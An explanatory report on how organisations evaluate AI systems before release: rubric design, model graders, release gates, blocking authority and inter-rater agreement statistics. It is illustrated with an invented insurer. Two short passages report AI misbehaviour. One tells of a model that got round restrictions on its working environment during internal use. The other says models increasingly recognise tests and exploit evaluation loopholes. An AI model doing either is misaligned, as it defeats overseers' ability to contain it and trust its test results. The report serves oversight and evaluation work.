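# Scoring Rubrics and Responsibility Assignments for AI Evaluation: Who Runs, Reviews and Can Block a Deployment

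## From test result to release decision

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI model or a product that runs on one. It may measure how well the model performs, what it is capable of, how easily someone can get round its safeguards, or what effects it could have on people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this broad sense, including assessments both before and after deployment. Evaluations can help an organisation decide whether to release a given version of a system to its users.

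A release decision takes more than a test. Somebody has to write down what a good output is, somebody has to score outputs against that description, and somebody has to approve or block the release. Organisations arrange this in very different ways, and there is little settled practice to copy. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards agency in early 2026, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

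In an invented example, an insurer runs its customer-service assistant on a language model from an outside developer and must decide whether to release a new version of that model. Evaluators score 200 conversations a day, and the current version passes 90% of them, or 180. Four people are involved in the decision. The evaluation lead designs and runs the tests, and an independent reviewer from outside the product team checks them. The product head is responsible for the assistant and wants the new version out soon. The chief risk officer is responsible for the damage if the assistant misinforms customers.

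At a 90% pass rate, twenty conversations fail every day, and the rate doesn't show how serious those failures are. The assistant may have been curt, or it may have told someone that a policy covered flood damage when it did not. The new version could also pass 90% of conversations but make more serious mistakes than the old one.

### Why an answer key is not enough

A short program can check some of the assistant's outputs, such as whether a reply contains the customer's policy number. Much ordinary software testing works this way and assumes that the same input always produces the same output. Language models don't meet that assumption, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) identifies this as the difficulty of testing products that use them. If a customer asks the invented insurer whether her policy covers a burst pipe, ten replies may all be correct in different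 words, and an eleventh may match the approved answer almost exactly but leave out a "not".

Some automatic metrics score a reply by how closely it resembles a reference text. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that this resemblance is an unreliable guide to whether a reply is factually correct, well reasoned or useful. A person therefore has to read and judge open-ended outputs.

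*Evaluators* score an AI system's output using a *rubric*, a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each. They score each *criterion*, such as "states correctly what the policy covers", separately. An *anchor* is a description or sample output that defines what a given score means. The review finds that rubrics often make scores more consistent, because they replace one vague overall impression with several narrower judgements about things an evaluator can observe.

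Who should judge a reply depends on the question. A claims specialist can tell whether a reply about an exclusion is correct. Most customers can't, but they know better whether the reply helped them. Customer satisfaction therefore measures perceived helpfulness fairly well but accuracy badly. Human evaluators also get tired, and they can agree with one another while still measuring the wrong thing, for instance by consistently preferring longer replies.

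Many organisations also use a *model grader*, an AI model that scores outputs with a rubric and costs much less per conversation. According to the review, model graders do well where the criteria are explicit and people mostly agree, and worse on tasks that are subjective or need expertise. Good results on one task are weak evidence about another, so the insurer would have to test a model grader on its own conversations before relying on it.

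Automatic checks, model graders and people also catch different failures. Maiorano compared a model grader with the automatic checks on a marketing assistant, using 60 cases that two human evaluators also scored. The model grader and the automatic checks agreed only slightly more often than chance, partly because the checks counted slow responses and wrongly routed requests as failures, and neither is visible in the text of a reply. The model grader also flagged poor content that the checks had missed. Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either instrument is broken, although 60 cases from one product can't show how common this pattern is.

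### What counts as a deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system into operational use. A system consists of a model, which is the trained program, together with its instructions (the prompt), the documents it can consult and the tools it can use. Launching a new model is the obvious case of deployment, but changing any other part of the system can also alter what users receive.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework applied to AI in criminal justice, builds this into its record-keeping. It treats the model, the prompt, the supporting documents, the rubric and the weight of each criterion as one configuration, and a team issues a new card each time it revises and re-evaluates that configuration. The framework assigns responsibility to the "deploying team", meaning whoever is accountable for putting the system in front of users, including an organisation that adopts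 a tool from elsewhere. By that definition the invented insurer is a deploying team. The model's developer has never seen the insurer's policy wordings, so it can't decide on the insurer's behalf whether the assistant explains them well.

Prompt changes are easy to underestimate because they look like editing, but the only way to know their effects is to run the tests again. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that well-intentioned additions to a prompt moved different abilities in different directions, among them keeping to a strict data format, citing sources and following instructions. An insurer that tells its assistant to be warmer, for example, may also make it vaguer about exclusions.

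Some changes happen without anyone at the deploying organisation planning them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new model versions and document collections grow, so it recommends continuous validation over a single check before launch. At the invented insurer, for example, a colleague in another department might upload next year's policy terms.

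Opening a system to new users is also a deployment, even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose the insurer has tried its assistant on motor policies and now opens it to customers with life insurance. Those customers will ask different questions, and wrong answers will have different consequences. Adding tools has a similar effect, because an assistant that can pay refunds can make different kinds of mistakes from one that can only explain them.

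*Internal deployment* is use of a model by the developer's own staff before or without public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that suggests such use should count as deployment even though no customer is involved. Staff had limited, monitored access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, including getting round restrictions on its working environment. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited use. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests anticipates every behaviour. The account is the company's own, but it is unflattering, and it shows a model causing trouble outside its test environment without any public launch.

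Others have moved in the same direction. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attaches different safeguards to research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Product quality and dangerous capabilities

The insurer evaluates quality, checking whether the assistant gives correct, clear answers and stays within the rules. A company that builds *frontier* models, the most capable ones, also has to evaluate dangerous capabilities. It tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, and whether it could escape human control.

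Answering more questions correctly is a reason to release the insurer's assistant, but a better score on a test of skills useful for building weapons is a reason to hold a model back or add safeguards first. Bengio and colleagues describe how many frontier developers have written this down as if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model shows it can give a novice meaningful help with such weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

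Doubt about a test result also counts differently when the possible harm is severe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers such harms, including a material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Nobody can test the real thing, so before deployment OpenAI runs tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. It treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and techniques may later draw out more. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also weighs attempts by human experts to provoke harmful behaviour and tests by outside parties. Where the company could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it, a standard that would block every release if an insurer applied it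 to tone of voice.

The two kinds of evaluation also run on different schedules, and different people act on the results. The invented insurer scores conversations every day. OpenAI may run lighter checks when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, and it decides every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models. A head of product can reasonably judge whether an assistant is polite enough, but some developers leave decisions about the most serious risks to a separate body. For example, NVIDIA requires an independent committee to approve the risk assessment for models in its highest risk class, according to Bengio and colleagues.

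Legal duties can follow the same division. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers providers of the most advanced models, not the systems that other companies build on them. The insurer would normally rely on its supplier to test for dangerous capabilities, but it can't rely on the supplier to test quality. The division isn't exact, because a customer-service assistant can also leak personal data or follow hidden instructions in an uploaded document. These are safety problems that the insurer's own tests should cover.

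### One release in order

At the invented insurer, the evaluation lead begins the release by assembling a set of customer questions and putting them to both the current version and the new one. The comparison is meant to catch a *regression*, a fall in quality or safety compared with the version now in use. Maiorano drew test questions from real use by staff, odd cases found along the way and deliberate attacks, and the collection grew from 59 scenarios to 133 over a four-week study. A fixed set would have missed anything users started doing after it was written.

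A result describes the system on the day of the test. If the supplier updates the model on Thursday, Monday's scores describe a version that customers no longer use. Whoever reads the result therefore has to ask whether it is recent enough, which depends on the *cadence*, the schedule on which evaluations run, including runs triggered by events such as an update or a complaint.

Next, evaluators and perhaps a model grader score the outputs, and the team needs to check whether it can trust the scores. Two evaluators may read the same rubric differently. An *agreement coefficient*, which measures how far evaluators agree beyond chance, can reveal this. The same evaluators may also apply an unchanged rubric more leniently in June than in January, a gradual change called *evaluator drift*. Komarla and Szymanski keep human and model scores separate and compare them on each criterion. A team can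 leave more of the scoring to the model grader on criteria where the gap is small, but people should keep reading the outputs where it is large.

Before anyone relies on the evaluation, the independent reviewer checks whether it included the kinds of questions that lead to customers being hurt, and whether the evaluation lead tested the version that will be released. Frontier models raise a further concern. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release. A reviewer cannot detect either behaviour from a summary score alone.

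Test results go to a *release gate*, which stops a release unless it meets stated evaluation conditions. The gate may have a *blocking threshold*, a result fixed in advance at which the release stops. Maiorano's gate passed a build that met every target, rejected one that fell far short on any measure, and sent narrow misses to the engineers for a decision. Over 38 evaluation runs and more than 20 internal releases, two builds were rejected outright. This shows that the gate does stop some builds, but two rejections in one company's product are weak evidence that it catches what it should. Komarla and Szymanski add that a team may never reach a version worth releasing, and they consider stopping there a legitimate outcome.

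Setting a threshold doesn't settle who can enforce it. The *decision owner* is the named person or body that approves or refuses a release. *Blocking authority* is the power to stop a release whether or not the decision owner agrees. Suppose the insurer's product head is the decision owner, and wants to release the new version even though it missed its threshold, because the old version is slow and expensive. That release would be an *override*, a recorded decision to release despite a failed gate or an objection from reviewers. The chief risk officer can stop it if they have blocking authority, but if they can only advise, the release goes ahead with their objection on file. The scores are the same either way, so it is worth checking, for any evaluation, whether someone can act on the results.

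After approval, the insurer can still choose how fast to proceed. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the existing process and the team records its answers without using them. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends releasing the new version to 5–10% of live traffic at first, watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version immediately if results get worse. This limited release catches problems that earlier tests missed while few customers are exposed to them, but it requires someone on duty with permission to switch back.

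Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as separate ways of measuring a model's behavior, each with its own blind spots. In adversarial auditing, auditors deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The invented insurer's method is simpler. It scores 200 conversations a day. The scores show whether the current version is getting worse, and they provide the 90% figure that the product head will want to compare with the next version's.

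## Writing a rubric that different people apply in the same way

The invented insurer's 90% pass rate depends on what its evaluators count as a pass. Suppose that so far they have answered one question about each reply: "Was the answer helpful, 1 to 5?" A customer writes that a burst pipe under her sink ruined the kitchen floor and asks whether her policy covers it. The assistant replies: "I'm so sorry, that sounds stressful. The good news is that your policy covers the damage to your floor. You can start a claim in the app at any time, and we'll guide you through it."

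The policy, also invented, does cover the floor but not the pipe repair, which the reply fails to mention. Customers must report damage within 30 days, so "at any time" is wrong. Three evaluators read the reply. One likes the warm tone and the direct answer and gives it a 5. Another notices that it omits the pipe repair and gives it a 3. The third remembers the 30-day limit and gives it a 2. Someone who saw only the average, 3.3, would think the reply was mediocre and wouldn't know that it could lose a customer her claim.

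One evaluator scored tone, another completeness and the third accuracy, because "helpful" could mean any of these. The three would probably agree on the facts if they talked. Most of the work in writing a rubric is making sure that evaluators judge the same thing.

### One overall score or separate criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement, as the insurer's 1-to-5 question does. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each quality, such as accuracy or tone. An atomic rubric breaks those qualities into the smallest possible yes/no statements, such as "gives the 30-day deadline".

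When a rubric scores each criterion separately, evaluators don't have to decide for themselves how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy. Separate scores also limit the halo effect, in which someone who likes a reply's tone judges its accuracy too generously. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, sends each criterion to the model grader in a separate request to limit this effect. A person could do something similar by scoring every reply on one criterion before starting the next, but would then have to read each reply several times.

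There is some direct evidence that this helps people as well as models. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, human evaluators agreed with each other more once they had a yes/no checklist for each task. In another, breaking graded scales into yes/no items had the same effect.

The main drawback is the time it takes to write the criteria. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for AI systems that research a question and write a long report. Its 101 questions and 2,593 criteria were all written by people and took more than 2,800 hours, or roughly an hour per criterion, including the work on the questions. The insurer can spend much less time, because most of its criteria apply to every conversation.

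A rubric may not need many criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of AI replies in which people had preferred one reply. In many pairs, the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each task, usually four to six. A model grader picked the preferred reply 75.4% of the time using two of these criteria and 85.3% of the time using eight. More criteria helped within that range, as long as the criteria were good.

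### Wording a criterion

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave their rubric writers six rules, several of which would help the insurer directly.

One rule is to split any criterion that joins two conditions with "and", such as "States what is covered and what is excluded". The sample reply correctly says the floor is covered but doesn't mention that the pipe is excluded, so one evaluator passes it and another fails it. Splitting the criterion removes that disagreement, but it makes the form longer and can hide a connection between the two conditions. A reply that says "You're covered" without mentioning the exclusion may mislead a customer more than two separate verdicts suggest. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in rubrics that add up scores as though every criterion were independent, when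 some only make sense if others are met.

Another rule is to include in the criterion any fact the evaluator needs. Abdoli and colleagues give the example of changing "Mentions the capital of Canada" to "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa". The first of the insurer's three evaluators didn't know about the 30-day limit, so being more careful wouldn't have helped her. A claims specialist can add the facts to the criteria for the insurer's fixed test questions. Nobody can do that in advance for the 200 live conversations a day, so evaluators reviewing those conversations need the relevant policy clause next to the reply. Someone also has to update the facts whenever the policy terms change, or evaluators will all agree on a wrong answer.

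The rules also forbid overlap, because two criteria that cover the same mistake punish it twice.

A rubric should replace words like "helpful", "clear" and "appropriate" with something an evaluator can point to in the text. A useful test is whether the evaluator could underline the words they based the verdict on. Chen and colleagues describe a scoring system that requires such evidence for every decision. The insurer would need 1,000 underlined passages a day to score 200 conversations on five criteria, so it might ask for them only on failures and a small sample of passes.

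Observable evidence can include things the customer didn't ask for. The customer with the burst pipe never asked about the plumber's bill, but she'd want to know about it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 45–50% of all failures came from either missing these unstated requirements or failing to connect information. A rubric that listed only explicit requests would have missed many of these failures.

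### Anchors

One evaluator may accept "get in touch with us" as a next step while another requires a link or a phone number. An anchor settles the disagreement by showing what counts as a next step.

Sharma and colleagues tested very short anchors by adding a few examples in brackets to each criterion. They measured how well model graders' verdicts matched those of human experts using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each type of verdict equally. With yes/no verdicts, agreement on one research system's reports rose modestly, from 0.733 to 0.760, and the gains for the other two systems were similar or smaller. The experiment compared people with models, so it doesn't show how much anchors help two people agree.

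Rao and Callison-Burch saw a similar gain when they gave a model grader five graded sample answers from a college chemistry exam. Its accuracy on 819 yes/no decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong, so anchors can also introduce errors.

One likely reason is that evaluators start looking for the anchor's wording instead of its meaning. The insurer can reduce this risk by giving two acceptable examples that look quite different. Anchors are also most useful for borderline replies, since evaluators don't need an example to recognise an obviously good one. Chen and colleagues describe research in which borderline examples reduced confusion between neighbouring scores.

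### Yes/no, a few levels or a long scale

With a yes/no criterion, evaluators can disagree only about where the line falls. But the criterion doesn't record degrees, so two evaluators who differ only slightly, and would have given a reply 2 and 3 out of 5, may now give it "no" and "yes".

Sharma and colleagues compared two-level verdicts with three-level verdicts that allowed "partially satisfied". Agreement between model graders and people was 0.72–0.76 with two levels and 0.53–0.57 with three. Some of that difference arose because the researchers produced the two-level version by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two verdicts. The three research systems finished in the same order either way, so partial credit added little to that ranking.

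Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a model grader on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference verdict 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with ordered levels, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly 38–58% of the time and was within one level 85–93% of the time. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the scale. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review, also reports that finer sets of labels lower agreement.

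The most careful comparison of numerical scales had less clear-cut results. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six model graders each score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from sentence similarity to open-ended answers. They then compared the students' average score with the models' average using an intraclass correlation, in which 1 means the scores match perfectly.

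| Scale | Agreement between people and models, all items | Agreement on open-ended answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Overall, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, so it doesn't simply fall as the number of points grows. On open-ended answers, which are the closest to customer-service replies, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, but that result is based on only 25 items. Evaluators could also give fractional scores on every scale, so the 0–5 scale offered more than six options, and the study didn't include a yes/no scale.

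The students were highly consistent with one another on all three scales (0.941 to 0.957). These values seem to describe the average of all 12 people's ratings, which is much steadier than ratings from the one or two evaluators an insurer would assign to a conversation. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people judging language were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or yes/no ones.

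It seems reasonable to use yes/no scores for whether a reply contains a given fact, and a few anchored levels for qualities that come in degrees. The evidence for a 0–10 scale is weak, and none of these studies supports using it as the default.

### The insurer's rubric, with weights and penalties

The insurer replaces its question about helpfulness with the five criteria below. A claims specialist fills in the facts about cover and exclusions for each test question, and the other criteria stay the same for every conversation.

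| Criterion | Scale and weight | Anchor: counts | Anchor: doesn't count | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the policy pays for the floor | Yes/no, +5 | "Your policy covers the damage to your floor" | "Most home policies cover this" | Yes, 5 points |
| States that the policy doesn't pay to repair the pipe | Yes/no, +4 | "You'd need to pay the plumber yourself" | "Some exclusions apply" | No, 0 points |
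| Names a way to start a claim | Yes/no, +3 | "Start a claim in the app" | "Get in touch with us" | Yes, 3 points |
| Uses plain wording | Three levels, +2 | No unexplained insurance terms (2 points), or only one (1 point) | Two or more unexplained terms | Top level, 2 points |
| Makes a false statement about cover, a deadline or a sum | Yes/no penalty, −5 | "You can claim at any time" | "Claim as soon as you can" | Present, −5 points |

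Sharma and colleagues and Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a total in essentially the same way. They add the points earned, subtract the penalties and divide by the highest possible positive total:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

The sample reply earns 10 points and loses 5. The positive weights add up to 14, so the reply scores 5/14, or 36%. Under the old question, its average was 3.3 out of 5. The new result also shows that the reply left out an exclusion and gave a false deadline. The evaluator who gave it a 5 for warmth now has nowhere to record that opinion, which is a loss if warmth matters to customers.

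Weights let the team decide in a single meeting that, for example, a missing exclusion is worse than a clumsy sentence, so evaluators don't have to decide this for every conversation. But the weights are still guesses, and a total such as 36% looks more precise than it is.

Totals can also hide a serious failure. A reply that earned all 14 points and then gave a false deadline would score 64%, while an honest reply with only the correct cover and plain wording would score 50%. The insurer presumably doesn't want the false reply to score higher. Sharma and colleagues point out that a 60% total could mean either a dangerous gap or a lack of polish, and they mark criteria with a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. The insurer can likewise fail any reply that contains a false statement, whatever its total.

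Penalties distinguish a wrong reply from an unhelpful one. Abdoli and colleagues asked models what nicknames Iraqis use for the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes. One model's reply met none of the five positive criteria, so it earned 0 of 37 points, and penalties for six errors lowered its score to −26. Rao and Callison-Burch's formula doesn't go below zero, so that reply would score the same as a blank one. This limit makes totals easier to read, but it hides the difference between giving wrong information and giving none.

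A detailed rubric doesn't make everyone equally strict. Abdoli and colleagues gave Egyptian and Iraqi experts the same rubric format and drafting rules, and found that the Egyptian group was more lenient in both the criteria it wrote and the verdicts it gave. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the models' better performance on Egyptian questions was real.

### "Cannot judge" and other awkward cases

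Sometimes an evaluator doesn't have enough information to decide, for example when the customer bought her policy years ago and the evaluator can't see the old terms. If the form offers only yes and no, one evaluator will give the reply the benefit of the doubt and another won't, and both verdicts will look like real judgements.

A "cannot judge" option removes that guesswork, but the team then has to decide how to count it. Rao and Callison-Burch offer four settings: leave the criterion out, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. If an evaluator can't judge the pipe exclusion in the sample reply and the insurer leaves it out, the reply's score rises from 36% to 50%, even though the reply hasn't changed. If the insurer counts it as a failure, the assistant loses points because a document is missing. It's safer to report the number of "cannot judge" verdicts separately.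 Evaluators should also give a reason for each one, since they can use the option to avoid a difficult decision.

Other cases need a written rule because the obvious reading of a criterion gives the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written one rewarded making up a rate of 3% and calculating correctly. The insurer will see many similar questions, such as when a customer doesn't say which policy she has. The right reply is to ask, but an evaluator who follows the table literally would fail it on cover. The rubric therefore needs a rule that a necessary question counts as meeting the cover and exclusion criteria. Each such rule settles a recurring argument, but a long list is hard to remember, and evaluators may stop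 looking at it.

Teams can't foresee all of these cases. Zhang and colleagues had people write criteria before seeing any replies, so that nobody could shape a criterion to suit a reply they already liked. But *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) cites research in which people often worked out their criteria only by looking at outputs. The insurer can do both by drafting the rubric without looking at replies, trying it on old conversations, adding rules for whatever goes wrong, and then freezing it before anyone sees the new version's answers.

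The freeze should include penalties. Abdoli and colleagues' experts wrote the penalties for each reply after reading it, which suits a detailed study of errors. When comparing two versions of an assistant, the same practice would let evaluators set harsher penalties for one version than the other.

### Rubrics that models write

Having a model write the criteria could save a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues tested how people judge with such criteria. Two experienced evaluators chose the better reply in each of 100 pairs drawn at random from RubricBench, once using criteria written by people and once using criteria written by Google's Gemini model. Gemini also judged the same pairs with each set of criteria.

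| Who judged | With human-written criteria | With model-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would get 50%, so people using the model-written criteria did only slightly better than chance. The figures measure accuracy, or how often a choice matched the recorded preference, and don't directly measure agreement between the two evaluators. But with only two options per pair, an accuracy of 92% means that the two people must have agreed on at least 84 of the 100 pairs. An accuracy of 61% doesn't guarantee that level of agreement. The sample was small and came from a collection of deliberately difficult pairs, so the gap would probably be narrower on ordinary tasks.

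The problem was mostly what the model-written criteria checked. One user asked for a program that would convert every possible database query from one format to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written criteria required the reply to admit this. The model-written criteria required it to cover "all cases" and use particular tools, so they favoured a reply that falsely claimed to do everything. Several automatic methods averaged more than 13 criteria per task and still missed about half of the human-written ones. Bad criteria can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues report a test in which simple model-written rubrics reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

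Having a model expand good human criteria doesn't seem to work well either. When Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite their criteria with extra qualifications and examples, agreement between people and model graders fell by what they describe as 15–20%. For one research system, it fell from 0.760 to 0.564. They suspect the longer versions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the originals. Their short human-written examples had raised agreement, so the effect of adding text depends on what it contains.

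Siro and colleagues tested whether models apply one another's rubrics consistently. In their framework, GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for four sets of texts, and models then used the criteria to score the texts. The criteria looked sensible, and many matched ones that people had used. When several models applied the same model-written rubric to everyday dialogue, their agreement ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the criterion. On summaries of biomedical articles, it was below 0.2 for every criterion and close to zero for some. Agreement with human scores was also poor on the biomedical texts, even with human-written rubrics. Questions about insurance cover are probably more like the biomedical summaries, because an evaluator has to know whether the content is true.

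GER-Eval used models that are now old. RubricBench included newer ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and human-written criteria still improved their accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have shrunk. The insurer could reasonably let a current model suggest criteria, have a claims specialist choose and edit them, and check the result against conversations the specialist has already judged.

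### Box-ticking and overall quality

A reply could meet every criterion in the insurer's table and still be poor. It might state what is covered, what is excluded and what to do next, but in a cold, disjointed paragraph that a worried customer has to reread. If the team adjusts the assistant to raise its rubric scores, it may well get more replies like that.

The strongest evidence for this worry comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (2026) covers 30 realistic legal tasks, with AI-written answers that the researchers produced at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored answers with a rubric and compared answers in pairs, giving about 1,500 judgements of each kind. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The attorneys were working in their own field, so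 lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use rubric totals to rank good work, but it matters less for a release decision. A comparison shows which of two replies is better, but both might contain the false deadline, and the insurer needs to know that. According to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, model graders that compare answers are also biased by the order and length of the answers. The review also reports that on US law exams, using the rubric to compare two answers worked as well as using it to score each one separately, so a team can compare answers without giving up its criteria.

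Chen and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely fails to track some standard of quality. This rules out a universal rubric, but it doesn't show that a rubric for insurance questions will fail. A more practical limit is that yes/no criteria separate bad replies from acceptable ones much better than they separate good replies from excellent ones. The survey also describes a study in which some rubric criteria predicted business results and others had almost no connection with them.

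Splitting a judgement into separate items can also make omissions harder to see. Chen and colleagues report that, on tasks where completeness was important, model graders that gave one overall judgement with a detailed rubric did better than graders that checked each item separately. An evaluator answering five small questions may not notice that the customer's main question went unanswered.

The insurer should therefore keep an overall judgement in two parts of the evaluation. After scoring the criteria, each evaluator answers "Would you send this reply to this customer?" and gives a one-sentence reason. The answer stays separate from the total. For a sample of questions, evaluators also compare the current version's reply with the new version's, shown in random order and without labels, and choose the better one. If an evaluator wouldn't send a reply that met every criterion, her reason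 may belong in the next edition of the rubric. If she would send a reply with a false deadline, the penalty still applies.

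## Measuring whether evaluators agree

The invented insurer wants to know whether two people using its rubric reach the same verdicts. It picks 100 of the assistant's replies, and two evaluators independently mark each one pass or fail.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies that evaluators rate the same way, but this can be high even when they never find the same problems. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching text, gives an example with 200 x-rays. Two radiologists each mark five as abnormal, with no overlap, so they agree on 95% of the x-rays but on none of the abnormal ones. In an example from the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, two observers agree on 68% of cases although their ratings are statistically unrelated.

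Some agreement happens by chance. If each evaluator passes 90% of replies at random, both will pass 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both will fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they'll agree on 82% without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa*, which Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

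Expected agreement comes from each evaluator's own pass and fail rates, as in the calculation above. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Here are two possible results for the insurer's 100 replies:

| | Mostly passes | Half passes, half fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both evaluators fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only one evaluator passes | 10 (5 each way) | 10 (5 each way) |
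| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When most replies pass, each evaluator fails ten, and the other fails only five of those ten. In the evenly divided sample, each evaluator fails 50, and the other also fails 45 of them. The evaluators agree on the same percentage of replies in both samples, but one evaluator's "fail" is much better evidence of a bad reply in the evenly divided one.

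### When failures are rare

A system nearly ready for release usually passes most of its tests, and safety tests in particular may find very few failures. Kappa tends to be low when failures are rare, even if the evaluators are careful. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) explains why, using a simple model in which evaluators are equally good at recognising good and bad cases and make their mistakes independently.

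Suppose each of the insurer's evaluators judges 95% of replies correctly. Under Gwet's model, they agree on 90.5% of replies, however many are bad. But kappa falls as bad replies become rarer, from 0.81 when half are bad to 0.61 when 10% are bad and 0.14 when 1% are bad.

If ten of 1,000 replies are bad, each evaluator catches nine or ten of them and wrongly fails about 50 good replies. These false alarms mostly fall on different replies, so of the roughly 59 replies one evaluator fails, the other fails only about 12. The evaluators are as careful as before, but a "fail" from either is now weak evidence that a reply is bad. A low kappa reflects that weakness fairly accurately, but it is misleading as a measure of how careful the evaluators are.

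The insurer can add failures to the sample, for example from old complaints, so that the evaluators have enough bad replies to agree or disagree about. Kappa will then describe that sample and not the live conversations, where failures are rarer. Whatever the sample, the insurer should publish the counts of joint passes, joint fails and disagreements next to kappa.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet's own answer to the problem was a different coefficient, *AC1*. He argued that kappa overstates chance agreement because it treats every verdict as a possible guess, when evaluators guess only on cases they find hard. In his model, a guess is a coin flip, so two evaluators agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe how often that happens, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the verdicts divide. With p as the average pass rate, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is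 highest when half the verdicts are passes. Half of that is the chance agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p))

For the insurer's mostly passing sample, 2p(1 − p) is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa of 0.44. For the evenly divided sample, both coefficients are 0.80.

Gwet illustrated the problem with two raters who classified 125 people and agreed on 94% of them. Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, was −0.03, which Gwet considered plainly wrong for raters who agreed so often. AC1 for the same data is 0.94. But the raters agreed only on positive cases. One found two negatives, the other found five, and they had none in common. The UCSF radiologists, who never agreed on an abnormal x-ray, would get an AC1 of 0.95.

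Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet's chance term is the rate at which two unrelated evaluators with the same pass rate would *disagree*. In the insurer's case, such evaluators would agree 82% of the time and disagree 18%, and AC1 subtracts the 18%. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more one-sided, even though chance agreement also becomes more likely. Two evaluators who each pass 90% of replies at random would have an AC1 of about 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each give 90% positive ratings and disagree as often as those rates allow. These raters still agree on 80% of cases, and they have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

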